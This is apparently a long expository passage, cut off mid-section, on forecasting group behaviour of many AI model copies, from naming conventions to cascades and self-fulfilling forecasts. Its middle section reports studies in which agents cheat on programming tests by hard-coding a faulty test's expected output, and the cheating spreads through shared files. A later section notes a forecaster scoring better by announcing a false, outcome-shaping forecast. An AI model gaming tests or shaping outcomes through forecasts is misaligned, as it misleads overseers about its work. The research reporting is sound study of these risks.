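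Each newcomer chose a page to write on, a name for itself and the wording of its note. In all three choices, its probability of picking an option was close to that option's share of what it could see. When a page made up a fifth of the list of recent edits, about a fifth of the newcomers who chose from the list picked it. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new names did too.

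The page in front of an agent had the greatest influence, followed by the list of recent edits, while anything older had little. When the usual wording on a page differed from the usual wording in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. The wiki consequently became a patchwork, with each page fairly consistent and different from the next. (The record contains what was visible on the wiki, not what each agent actually read.)

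For a choice between two wordings, A and B, the researchers describe the response as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ,

where ρ is the share of A among the uses in view. The number μ_A is the probability of writing A when only B is in view, and μ_B is the reverse. These two numbers represent the model's own habits. Together they averaged 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation, but only 0.09 for terms that the agents had invented on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test.

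When both numbers are close to zero, the agents are almost pure copiers, and the policy hardly favours either wording. Suppose a page starts with one use of "R4" and one of "#4", and each newcomer copies one earlier use picked at random. The final share of "R4" is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, which is a standard result in probability theory. Someone who knew this policy perfectly could predict that the share on each page would settle, but to predict where, they would also have to know who wrote first.

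### How cheating spreads

Choosing "R4" over "#4" does no harm, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating on programming problems. The experiments covered 20,111 agents. In each problem, one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Every agent was instructed not to cheat in this way.

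Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its copies worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put copies in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so successful cheats received that label. Of the copies that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

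Both percentages describe the same policy in different contexts, and they allow a rough forecast. If copies cheat independently with probability 0.07 in the first round, a team of 4 has a 25% chance of producing at least one cheat, and a team of 16 has a 69% chance. If 94% of copies cheat once a cheat is on file and 4% cheat otherwise, the expected rate in the second round is about 27% in the small teams and 66% in the large ones. A copy's prediction that it would cheat 7% of the time, though correct for the first round, would be far too low for the second round in teams of either size.

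The actual teams started worse than this, with 33% cheating in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single copies that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while copies in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. So the wording of the instructions caused part of the apparent effect of working in a team.

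In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats on file and measured the response function of three models directly.

| Accepted cheats on file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For all three, the first cheat made much more difference than the next two. Claude Opus 5.5 showed no contagion and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Contagion therefore depends on the policy, so a forecaster would have to measure it for each model.

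Having an AI reviewer check the code helped only in part. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the copies that then saw a cheat on file still cheated. They may have taken it as a working method, since no correct solution could pass the test. A warning in the team chat from an honest copy worked well if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. Once the system had accepted it, 82% cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

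Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent set to cheat in every round. Agents saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The policy, the networks and the planted cheater were the same, so the outcome must have depended on something in the problem. The spread of cheating on one problem is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether it will spread on another.

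### What reaches each copy

Influence can also fade as a group grows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, separate how often a piece of social information reaches a decision from how much it changes the decision. For a group of size N, they write the total effect as

E(N) = Σ q_j(N) Δ_j(N) + interactions,

where j stands for a route by which information travels, q_j is the share of decisions it reaches, and Δ_j is the change it causes when it does. The last term covers cases where several routes affect one another.

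The researchers first tested this on simple agents with fixed rules. An agent whose partner had treated it badly told four others, who could then punish the offender. When the group was made a hundred times larger, the share of decisions in which the agent had heard about its partner fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and punishment nearly disappeared, even though the agents' rules had not changed. Putting the reports in a public record kept the share near 0.93 in groups of every size.

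Language models behaved similarly in a game where each agent decides whether to give something to its partner. Gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but did not affect any of 945 decisions in a group of 64. The danger in Vaid's teams was that a cheat reached everyone through a shared file, whereas here a useful warning reached almost no one. A forecaster can often use the system's design to calculate how many agents such information will reach, without knowing anything about the model.

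The size of the response is harder to determine because it depends on wording. When a report gave only a count, such as five participants complaining about a partner, the models responded to the number of complaints, and Wu and Xiao detected no effect of the group's stated size. The group's size did affect the decision when they added the percentage. The policy can also change without notice. The rate at which agents gave when they had no information rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name stayed the same.

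A developer who tests a model with fresh copies will rarely see the contexts that determined these outcomes, because such contexts hardly exist until a group produces them. Examples are a file containing a teammate's accepted cheat and a memory of five turns in which the partner kept choosing the other word. A developer can write these contexts by hand, as these researchers did, but only after thinking of them.

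A copy inside the group does meet other copies, but it sees only a small part of the group. When a large naming-game group is evenly split between two words, about one copy in sixteen has just met five partners in a row who chose the same word. Half of those copies have reason to think the group is settling on the first word, and half have reason to think it is settling on the second. On the wiki, an agent could read a page where everyone wrote "R4" while the next page used "#4" throughout.

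## Calculating the group outcome from the policy, and how errors grow

A forecaster who has a response function can calculate a group's course round by round. They start from what the copies have done so far, work out what each copy will see, and look up how likely it is to take each action. Adding up those probabilities gives the group's new state, which is the starting point for the next round. The naming-game forecasts used this method with response functions that researchers had measured. A model relying on self-knowledge would have to describe its own response function, and that description is likely to contain errors. Errors from each round carry into the next, where they may shrink or grow.

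### A two-point error that reverses the forecast

Suppose that before advising a bank customer, each copy looks up the latest advice of two other copies at random. If the two agree, it gives the same advice. If they disagree, it looks up another two, until it finds a pair that agree. In a very large group where a share x of the copies advise leaving the bank, the share in the next round is

x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

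This squares the odds each round, so odds of 1 to 2 for advice to leave become 1 to 4 in the next round and 1 to 16 in the one after.

| Share at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.5% | 3.3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 32% | 18.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 49% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 0.6% |
| 51% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 78.2% | 99.4% |

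A forecaster who knows the response function perfectly can still predict the wrong outcome if their estimate of the starting percentage is off by two points. If the true figure is 49% and they estimate 51%, they will predict that almost every customer will be advised to leave, when almost none will. The same error is harmless when the true figure is 30%, because an estimate of 32% leads to the correct prediction.

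Near the tipping point at 50%, the group's distance from it doubles each round, so halving the error in measuring the starting state keeps the forecast accurate for only about one more round.

### Cascades of shared posts

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested such a calculation on groups of 1,000 agents, all copies of the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent follows some of the others, called its contacts. A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing a political post, such as "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." Whenever more of an agent's contacts share the post, the agent learns how many have shared it so far and decides whether to share it too. It does not remember its earlier decisions and cannot take back a share.

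The researchers first measured the response function f(m, k), the chance that an agent with k contacts shares the post in one decision when m of those contacts have already shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155.

An agent may get several chances to share, so the next step is to combine them. An agent with m sharing contacts has faced the decision with one sharing contact, then with two, and so on. The probability that it has shared by then is

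F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) (1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

For example, if the single-decision probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an agent with three sharing contacts would have shared with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

The last step is to find how far the post spreads. Let ρ be the share of agents who start the cascade, and let q be the probability that a randomly chosen contact ends up sharing. That contact either was a starter or shared because of its own other contacts, each of which also shares with probability q. So q has to satisfy

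q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_k A(k, q).

Here w_k is the share of connections that lead to an agent with k contacts, and A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares. To get A, the researchers average F(m, k) over the possible numbers of sharers among its other k − 1 contacts:

A(k, q) = Σ_m C(k − 1, m) q^m (1 − q)^(k − 1 − m) F(m, k),

where C(k − 1, m) counts the ways to choose m contacts out of k − 1. To solve the equation, they set q to zero on the right-hand side, calculate a new q, put that back in, and continue until q stops changing. A similar sum over all the agents then gives the final share of sharers.

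This procedure predicted the full simulations well on three kinds of network, including how many starters a post needed to reach at least half of the group. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The agreement is less surprising given that the agents saw only the post and the two numbers, and the researchers had measured the response to every combination. The experiment tests how much a forecaster can leave out and still predict the group outcome.

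The number of contacts affects how likely an agent is to share a post, even when the fraction who have shared it is the same. An agent almost never shared a post after 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it (a probability of at most 0.01), but after 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini then repeated the forecasts with a response function that used only the fraction, averaged over all the numbers of contacts in the network. On the most uneven networks, where a few agents have very many contacts, the predicted final share was off by 0.17 to 0.38 on average.

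That average was crude because it gave every number of contacts the same weight, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts supplied 94% of it. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents had it still did not remove the error. Treating every agent as if it stood in one large crowd did even worse in nearly every case. A copy asked how it would react if "a fifth of the others" had done something might answer correctly for one group size but give a forecaster the wrong response function for other sizes.

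The right measurement took about two million queries per post. A single cascade on the most uneven network involves at most about 6,000 decisions, so the measurement took as many queries as running more than 300 cascades. It is worthwhile if the forecaster wants to compare many networks, or to predict a group too large or too dangerous to run.

### Why errors are largest at the tipping point

The equation for q also shows where a small error in the response function does most damage. Suppose the forecaster's response function is slightly too low, so that the forecast misses one sharer. That sharer would have persuaded s others on average, who would each have persuaded s more. The forecast therefore misses

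1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

sharers in all, as long as s is below 1. With s at 0.5 the original error doubles, with s at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and with s at 0.99 it grows a hundredfold. In the equation, s is the slope of the right-hand side at the solution. It reaches 1 at the tipping point, where the cascade jumps from a small one to one that covers most of the network. So whether the post will spread at all is the prediction most sensitive to errors in the response function, and an overseer will probably want that prediction more than any other.

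Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gives a general rule for how errors build up over time. The paper's method is to replace each language-model agent with a cheap statistical imitation and run a large society of imitations on a laptop. Suppose that the imitation misjudges the next state of the group by at most ε in each round, and that a gap between two states grows by at most a factor L from one round to the next. After T rounds, the total error is at most

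ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T − 1)).

If each round adds an error of 0.1 percentage points and L is 0.5, the total error never exceeds 0.2 points, however long the group runs. If L is 1, the total can reach 1 point after ten rounds. If L is 2, as it is at the 50% mark in the bank example, the limit after ten rounds is 102 points, which is uninformative because an error in a percentage can't exceed 100 points. The rule uses the largest growth that occurs anywhere, so it overstates the possible error for a group that stays away from its tipping point.

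The same paper explains when a forecaster may use the group's average in place of what each copy sees. If all the copies see the same figure, such as a published inflation rate, the error comes only from chance and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of copies, N, grows. If different copies see different things, part of the error may remain however large the group is. In the bank example, suppose half of the copies see that 10% of others advise leaving, while the other half see 50%. The first half then advise leaving with probability 0.012 and the second half with probability 0.5, so the share advising leaving in the next step is about 26%. A forecaster who assumes that every copy sees the average of 30% predicts 15.5%, and adding more copies doesn't reduce the gap.

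This matters sooner when the response is more curved. Itkin fitted two responses from a simulated economy in which DeepSeek plays the households. When each household received its own slightly different signal, the error for how much to consume would keep shrinking until there were about 25,000 households, because that response is almost a straight line. The response for whether to work levels off sharply, and its error stopped shrinking at about 29 households.

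### Tiny errors in many decisions

Another way to limit the error starts from single decisions. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) combines standard results from probability theory to show how accurately a forecaster must know each agent to guarantee a forecast for the group.

The inaccuracy of a single prediction is its *divergence* from the truth. If an agent acts with probability p and the forecaster believes the probability is p′, the divergence is

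p ln(p / p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′)),

measured in units called nats. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A forecaster who believes 50.7% when the truth is 50% has a divergence of about 0.0001 nats, which is an extremely small error for a prediction about a language model.

The divergence for the whole group over all its rounds is a sum:

D = Σ over rounds (dependence between agents + Σ over agents of each agent's divergence).

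Both terms are averages over the histories that the real group could have. For any quantity with a limited range, such as the share of agents who act, the error in its predicted average is then at most

range × √(D / 2).

Suppose the agents choose independently once the history is fixed, so the dependence term is zero. With a divergence of 0.0001 nats per decision, 1,000 agents and 10 rounds, D is 1 nat. The error can then be as large as √0.5, or 0.71 of the range, so a forecaster who is almost exactly right about every agent can guarantee very little about the group. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, they would need a divergence of at most 0.0000005 nats per decision, which means knowing a probability of 50% to within about 0.05 percentage points. Models' reports of their own rates are far less accurate than that.

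The actual error can be far smaller than the guarantee allows. If the agents ignored one another, an error of 0.7 points in every agent's probability would produce an error of 0.7 points in the predicted share, in a group of any size. The guarantee is looser because it has to cover every kind of group, including those that amplify small errors, as the bank example does near 50%.

The dependence term matters even when the forecaster knows every agent's probability exactly. For example, 1,000 agents might each choose yes with probability 0.5 but always make the same choice, because something the forecaster left out of the history affects them all. A forecaster who treats them as independent predicts about 500 yeses, but the group produces either 0 or 1,000. Each agent's divergence is zero, while the dependence term is 999 × ln 2, or about 692 nats.

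### Predicting the agents but not the group

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such forecasts, with about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents. The agents in a group usually ran on the same model but had different personas. For eight rounds they exchanged short messages and gave their opinions on a mathematics problem or a political statement. Some pairs of agents were friendly and some unfriendly, and each agent's instructions separated the messages it received from friendly agents from those it received from unfriendly ones.

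The researchers borrowed their response function from the physics of magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. With opinions written as +1 and −1, the probability that an agent's next opinion is +1 is

The formula is 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = a × (sum of friendly neighbours' opinions) + b × (sum of unfriendly neighbours' opinions) + g.

The weights a and b measure how strongly each kind of neighbour influences the agent, and g is the agent's own leaning, which depends on its persona and the question. The researchers fitted these numbers to recorded changes of opinion and tested the result on new questions.

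On the scale used, predicting that no agent changes its mind from one round to the next scores 50%. Given the real opinions in one round, the rule scored between 75% and 86% on the next round, depending on the model and the kind of question. Given only the starting opinions, so that it had to calculate all eight rounds itself, it scored between 61% and 77%. Assuming that every agent keeps its first opinion scored between 53% and 65% over the same eight rounds, so the rule's advantage was modest. The rule did about as well in a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

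The forecasts were more accurate for how often each kind of group outcome would occur. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their first majority and those that switched to the opposite one. The predicted share of each type was off by about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics. The rule overestimated how often individual agents went back and forth, but those errors largely cancelled out in the totals.

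But errors about individuals don't always cancel. Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of these groups with response functions that used different information. Adding the neighbours' opinions to a rule based on the group's average improved predictions of single agents in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test, and improved the forecast of the group's average opinion in 14 of the 16. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved predictions of single agents in 15 of the 16 but did not clearly improve the group forecast.

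For groups of Llama agents discussing political statements, a rule that included the neighbours' opinions predicted single agents much better than one that ignored all interaction, but it predicted the group's average opinion worse. The average penalty for wrong probabilities about single agents fell from 0.224 to 0.145, while the error in the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.171 to 0.531. Itkin picked this case because the reversal was so clear, and it is not typical.

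One possible cause is that a test of single predictions starts each time from what the real group did, while a group forecast continues from its own previous predictions. Those predictions can lead the forecast into situations that the real group never reached and that were not used to fit the rule.

A rule can also fail when the real group reaches situations that the measurements did not cover. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 copies of a model on a circle. In each round, every copy read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, move back or stay put. Nobody told the copies to gather in one place.

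Whether the copies gathered depended on how the software described the others' positions. When GPT-5.4 mini copies got a summary of six numbers, they gathered in all twelve runs in which they could move towards one another, but they gathered in none when they got a table of how many copies were in each part of the circle. When each move was large, Claude Haiku 4.5 copies gathered in every run with the table and in none with the summary. The detail missing from the summary doesn't fully explain the effect, because GPT-5.4 mini also chose differently when the researchers showed it two tables with the same figures but different labels. A forecaster therefore needs to know the policy, the positions of all the copies, and the wording used to describe those positions to each copy.

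Ezaki and colleagues then fitted a statistical stand-in for the GPT model's responses to each of the three descriptions. All three stand-ins predicted the model's choices well on artificial arrangements kept out of the fitting. For the two tables, the artificial arrangements were too unlike the ones that real groups produced, so the researchers went no further with those stand-ins. The stand-in for the summary failed by predicting that copies would stay put in many arrangements where the GPT model moved.

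The model's response to the summary changes abruptly, which may be why this mistake was easy to make. The model mostly stayed still when the other copies formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, but a slight imbalance between the groups made it move. After the researchers revised the stand-in to distinguish such cases, it predicted the average behaviour of 44 new runs better, though it still missed some final outcomes. They found the fault only because they checked the stand-in against arrangements taken from real groups.

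### Unknown contacts

Even with an exact response function, the forecaster needs to know which copies can see one another. In one example from El and colleagues, the same agents answered the same question under two patterns of connections. The group kept its initial majority in all four runs with the first pattern and switched to the other side in all four runs with the second. Such clear cases were uncommon in their data, but they show that the connections alone can decide the outcome.

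Baumann and Starnini note that people rarely know the full structure of a real social network, and that it changes as accounts join, leave and form new links. A new network may also contain agents with more contacts than any whose responses have been measured, and it is unclear whether the response function holds for them.

Somebody else may be able to supply the forecaster's missing information. The company that runs a platform has records of who follows whom, and a developer who builds a team of agents decides which of them share a file. A copy without such information can't work out the connections from its policy.

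### When there is no shortcut

A forecaster with all the necessary information might still need as much time as the group takes. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* (Moore, 1997) studies grids of cells that are either on or off. In each round, every cell takes the majority state among itself and its neighbours. In three dimensions, a cell has six neighbours, so at least four of the seven cells must be on for it to be on in the next round.

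Moore showed how to build a computer out of such cells. A row of cells that each have three votes, one short of a majority, acts as a wire. When the first cell turns on, it gives the next cell its fourth vote, and the signal travels down the row. If three wires meet at a cell that already has two votes, the cell turns on only when two of the wires carry a signal, which makes it an AND gate. If the cell already has three votes, one signal is enough, which makes it an OR gate. The starting pattern can therefore contain any circuit of AND and OR gates, and predicting whether a certain cell will turn on means working out the circuit's output.

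This makes the prediction *P-complete*, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems require working through the steps in order. If so, no method can always predict the cells in dramatically less time than it takes to run them, even with a very large number of processors working in parallel.

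Prediction is easy in one dimension. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2026) proved in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* that it is as hard on flat grids as on three-dimensional ones. Moore had thought that a fast method might exist for flat grids, where wires cannot pass over one another. In their proof, every wire eventually carries a signal, and whether it arrives early or late distinguishes true from false, which lets two signals cross without being mixed up.

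These results matter most for a model that has to answer immediately. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a word, no matter how many rounds the group will run, so it probably can't always predict the result of a long chain of interactions in a single pass. It can work through the rounds one by one if it writes out its reasoning or runs a program, but then it is simulating the group.

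The proofs still leave much room for forecasting. They concern the exact state of one chosen cell in the worst case, and a computer can always find that state by simulation. On a flat grid of n by n cells, the pattern settles down, or starts alternating between two states, after a number of rounds that grows no faster than n². An overseer usually wants a total rather than the state of one cell, and the contacts in a large crowd of copies are unlikely to form a carefully designed circuit. The cascade equation, for example, gives the final share of sharers without simulating any of the 1,000 agents. A team of copies that pass partial results to one another to solve a hard problem is more like the circuit, and letting the team work may be the quickest way to learn what it will conclude.

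### What remains a matter of chance

Even if the forecaster knows the policy, the starting contexts and every connection, and has unlimited computing power, the copies still choose their actions at random, with the probabilities that the policy gives. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and connections. The four runs often ended in different types of outcome, in which case no single forecast could have named the right type for all of them.

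Of the three limits, only this one holds in principle. Better records can reveal the connections, and a forecaster with enough time can do without a shortcut, but the policy doesn't contain the random draws. The forecaster can still calculate the probability of each outcome.

How much this limit matters depends on the size of the group and how close it is to a tipping point. In the bank example, suppose each copy's first advice is to leave with probability 0.49, and the copies then follow the same rule as before. With 1,000 copies, chance puts the group on the "wrong" side of the tipping point about three times in ten. With a million, this almost never happens. When copies simply repeat what they find, as on the wiki, the first few choices can affect the outcome however large the group becomes.

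## Forecasts that the copies themselves act on

The copies on the wiki and in the cheating experiments reacted to what others had already done. A copy can also act on what it expects the others to do, and its forecast then helps cause or prevent the predicted result.

### A bar with room for sixty

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a problem named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, but nobody can find out beforehand how many will. People go if they expect fewer than 60 to come, and otherwise stay at home.

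If the people are replaced with 100 copies of a model that all use the same fixed rule to forecast attendance from the same record, their shared forecast will always be wrong. For example, if the rule is to expect last week's number, which was 35, all 100 copies go. The next week they all expect 100 and stay at home, and the week after that they all expect nobody and go. A cleverer rule doesn't help, even if each copy knows exactly what the others will predict, because all the copies go when the shared forecast is below 60 and none go otherwise.

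The copies do much better if each goes with probability 0.6. With 100 copies, expected attendance is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5, though more than 60 still attend on 46% of nights. With a million copies and room for 600,000, the standard deviation is about 490. Every copy can therefore forecast the total accurately, even though it can't predict whether it will go itself.

Arthur notes that expecting fewer than 60 with probability 0.6, and more with probability 0.4, is a Nash equilibrium, so nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. The exact figure depends on the payoffs. If a crowded night is as bad as a quiet one is good, and staying at home is worth nothing, each person goes with a probability of about 0.59 in equilibrium.

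Arthur's simulated people reached an average attendance of 60 without choosing at random. Each had several forecasting rules, such as "the same as two weeks ago" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had recently been most accurate. At any time, about 60% of the rules in use predicted a quiet night and 40% a crowded one, but the rules in each group kept changing. Zambrano (2004) later analysed the problem as a game and showed mathematically how this way of learning shapes attendance. This way of learning works because people have different rules. Arthur leaves readers to consider what would happen if everybody had the same set, as copies that share a policy and a record do.

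Language models have played versions of this game. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) used agents that could talk to one another. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), attendance among the 20 agents settled slightly above the bar's capacity.

A closer test for copies comes from Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. Four copies of a model each decide, without communicating, whether to take part in something. The group's loss is

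(f − q)²,

where f is the share that takes part and q is the target, here one third. Independent choices with probability one third give an average loss of 0.056, while nobody taking part gives 0.111.

The instructions did not ask for random choices, but each copy usually saw an identifier made of random digits. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range. When each copy had its own identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four copies saw the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous and the loss rose to around 0.2, although the average rate of taking part hardly changed. Other identifiers began with the time they were created. These differed between copies but all fell in the lowest third, so more than 90% of copies took part.

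Ezaki and colleagues predicted these losses closely from earlier measurements of single copies. Their predictions failed when they simply numbered the copies 1 to 4. GPT-6 Sol's copy 3 then always took part, and copy 2 almost never did.

Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently of one another reduced the problem but did not remove it. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each copy its own random number worked. In all 768 answers from three models, the copy took part if its number was below one third and stayed out otherwise.

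### When a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their reasoning. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

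R(P) = P.

Such a value is a *fixed point*. One must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and if forecasts and outcomes stay within the same limits. For example, if both are shares between 0 and 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Because R is continuous, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

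The developer expects 106,000 of a million savers to be told to leave the bank. If putting a forecast into every copy's instructions made the copies more cautious, so that the total fell by 4 for every 10 savers in the forecast, a forecast of 106,000 would lead to only 63,600 savers being told to leave. A forecast of about 75,700 would come true, because it would lower the total from 106,000 to about that number.

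To find this number, the developer has to know how copies react to a forecast, including how far they believe it. Palacio-Vera points out that every degree of belief gives a different fixed point, and that forecasters may never find the right one even though it exists. The developer has an advantage over an economist, because it can test the model's reaction to several different forecasts in fresh sessions. Repeatedly publishing the latest total also works here, giving 106,000, 63,600, 80,560, 73,776 and so on towards the fixed point. If each 10 customers in the forecast reduced the total by more than 10, the published figures would swing further and further from it.

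The guarantee doesn't apply when the reaction jumps, as it does at the bar, where attendance falls from 100 to 0 once the forecast passes 60. It can also fail in more realistic settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

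A forecaster can handle the jump by randomising, but the forecasts may then be right only on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average however abruptly people react, and that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make them from observed reactions. At the bar, the forecaster could announce 59.9 with probability 0.6 and 60.1 with probability 0.4. Attendance would be 100 after the first announcement and 0 after the second, so forecasts and attendance would both average about 60, but the forecast would be wrong by at least 40 every night. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass strict tests of whether they match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

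Another remedy is for the copies to react gradually. Suppose a copy's probability of going falls evenly from 1, when the forecast is 50, to 0, when it is 70. A public forecast of 58.3 then makes each copy go with probability 0.583, so expected attendance is 58.3. A policy with some randomness can therefore allow a correct public forecast where a deterministic one does not.

### When several forecasts would come true

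Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. A group of trackers can have several fixed points, which are forecasts that stay correct when the group acts on them.

Suppose the developer announces what share of the copies will advise leaving the bank, and the copies respond using the squaring rule from the earlier bank example, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into 1 to 4. A forecast of 0%, 50% or 100% would come true. Knowing the policy is not enough to tell which outcome will occur, because that depends on which forecast the copies believe. Palacio-Vera concludes that, among trackers, a forecaster whom everybody believes can make a correct public prediction even if they cannot make a correct private one, which would make credibility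 the main obstacle.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses why rewarding a forecaster for accuracy doesn't ensure an honest forecast either. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank failure makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing certain failure raises the true probability to 0.8 and reduces the expected error to 0.20. This false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Announcing that failure is impossible lowers the true probability to 0.2 but scores just as well, so the forecaster can't improve its score by choosing the safer announcement.

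### Predicting a choice while making it

A copy deciding whether to go to the bar has to forecast the choices of 99 others that reason as it does. If it expects them to choose whatever it chooses, forecasting their choices also means forecasting its own before it has made it. Some philosophers hold that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their options while deciding between them, a thesis known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of it in 1977.

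Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supports the thesis with an argument about bets. Suppose you prefer red wine to white, and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you order red. The choice is yours, so you can buy the bet at any price below $10, order red and make a sure profit. If the price you would pay measures your probability, you must be certain that you will order red. White is then not a real possibility, and you have nothing left to decide. Levi argues that you can't use such probabilities for their usual purpose, which is to calculate which option is best. He doesn't claim that they are contradictory.

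Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that being willing to take the bet *and* order red does not mean being willing to take the bet alone. People who doubt that they will order red might reasonably refuse to pay nearly $10 for the bet. Levi replies that someone who controls both choices cannot have this doubt, and that someone who lacks that control is not deliberating. They therefore disagree partly about whether a betting price still measures belief when the person betting controls the result.

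Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the thesis. People who are still deciding are uncertain about what they will do, and probability is the standard way to represent uncertainty. They can also compare possibilities, for instance by judging that they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port. Hájek also argues that the thesis would rule out probabilities for far more than a person's own choices. Suppose you are sure that a twin facing the same decision will choose as you do. If you are not allowed to assign a probability to your own choice, you are not allowed to assign one to your twin's either.

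Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the two sides often disagree only about what words such as "prediction" and "belief" mean.

The twin is much like a copy, so the thesis affects some forecasts of other copies. If all 100 copies are certain to make the same choice, a copy that accepts the thesis cannot assign a probability to the bar being overcrowded while it is deciding. It can still work out what follows from each option, because Levi objects only to *unconditional* probabilities. If it goes, everyone goes and the bar is overcrowded, and if it stays at home, the bar is empty. Both results are bad, so it has reason to consider a third option, going with probability 0.6.

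If the copy already knows that the policy is to go with probability 0.6 and that each copy draws its choice independently, however, its own choice is no further evidence about the others. It can expect 59.4 of the other 99 to go, without assigning any probability to its own choice. The thesis therefore matters only to the extent that a copy treats its own decision as evidence about the rest.

Even where the thesis applies, it restricts only the copy that is deciding. An engineer, or another session of the same model with no decision to make, can forecast what the whole group will do. But a forecast can fail if the deciding copy sees it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that full information about a free agent may not be enough to predict its choice, even if the agent never chooses at random. A simple example is a copy that reads each forecast of its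 choice and then does the opposite. An engineer can predict its choice perfectly, but only if the copy doesn't see the prediction.

### Matching a copy and avoiding one

Models adjust their choices when they have to anticipate one another, but they are much better at matching than at differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and about 300 people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player's answer, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

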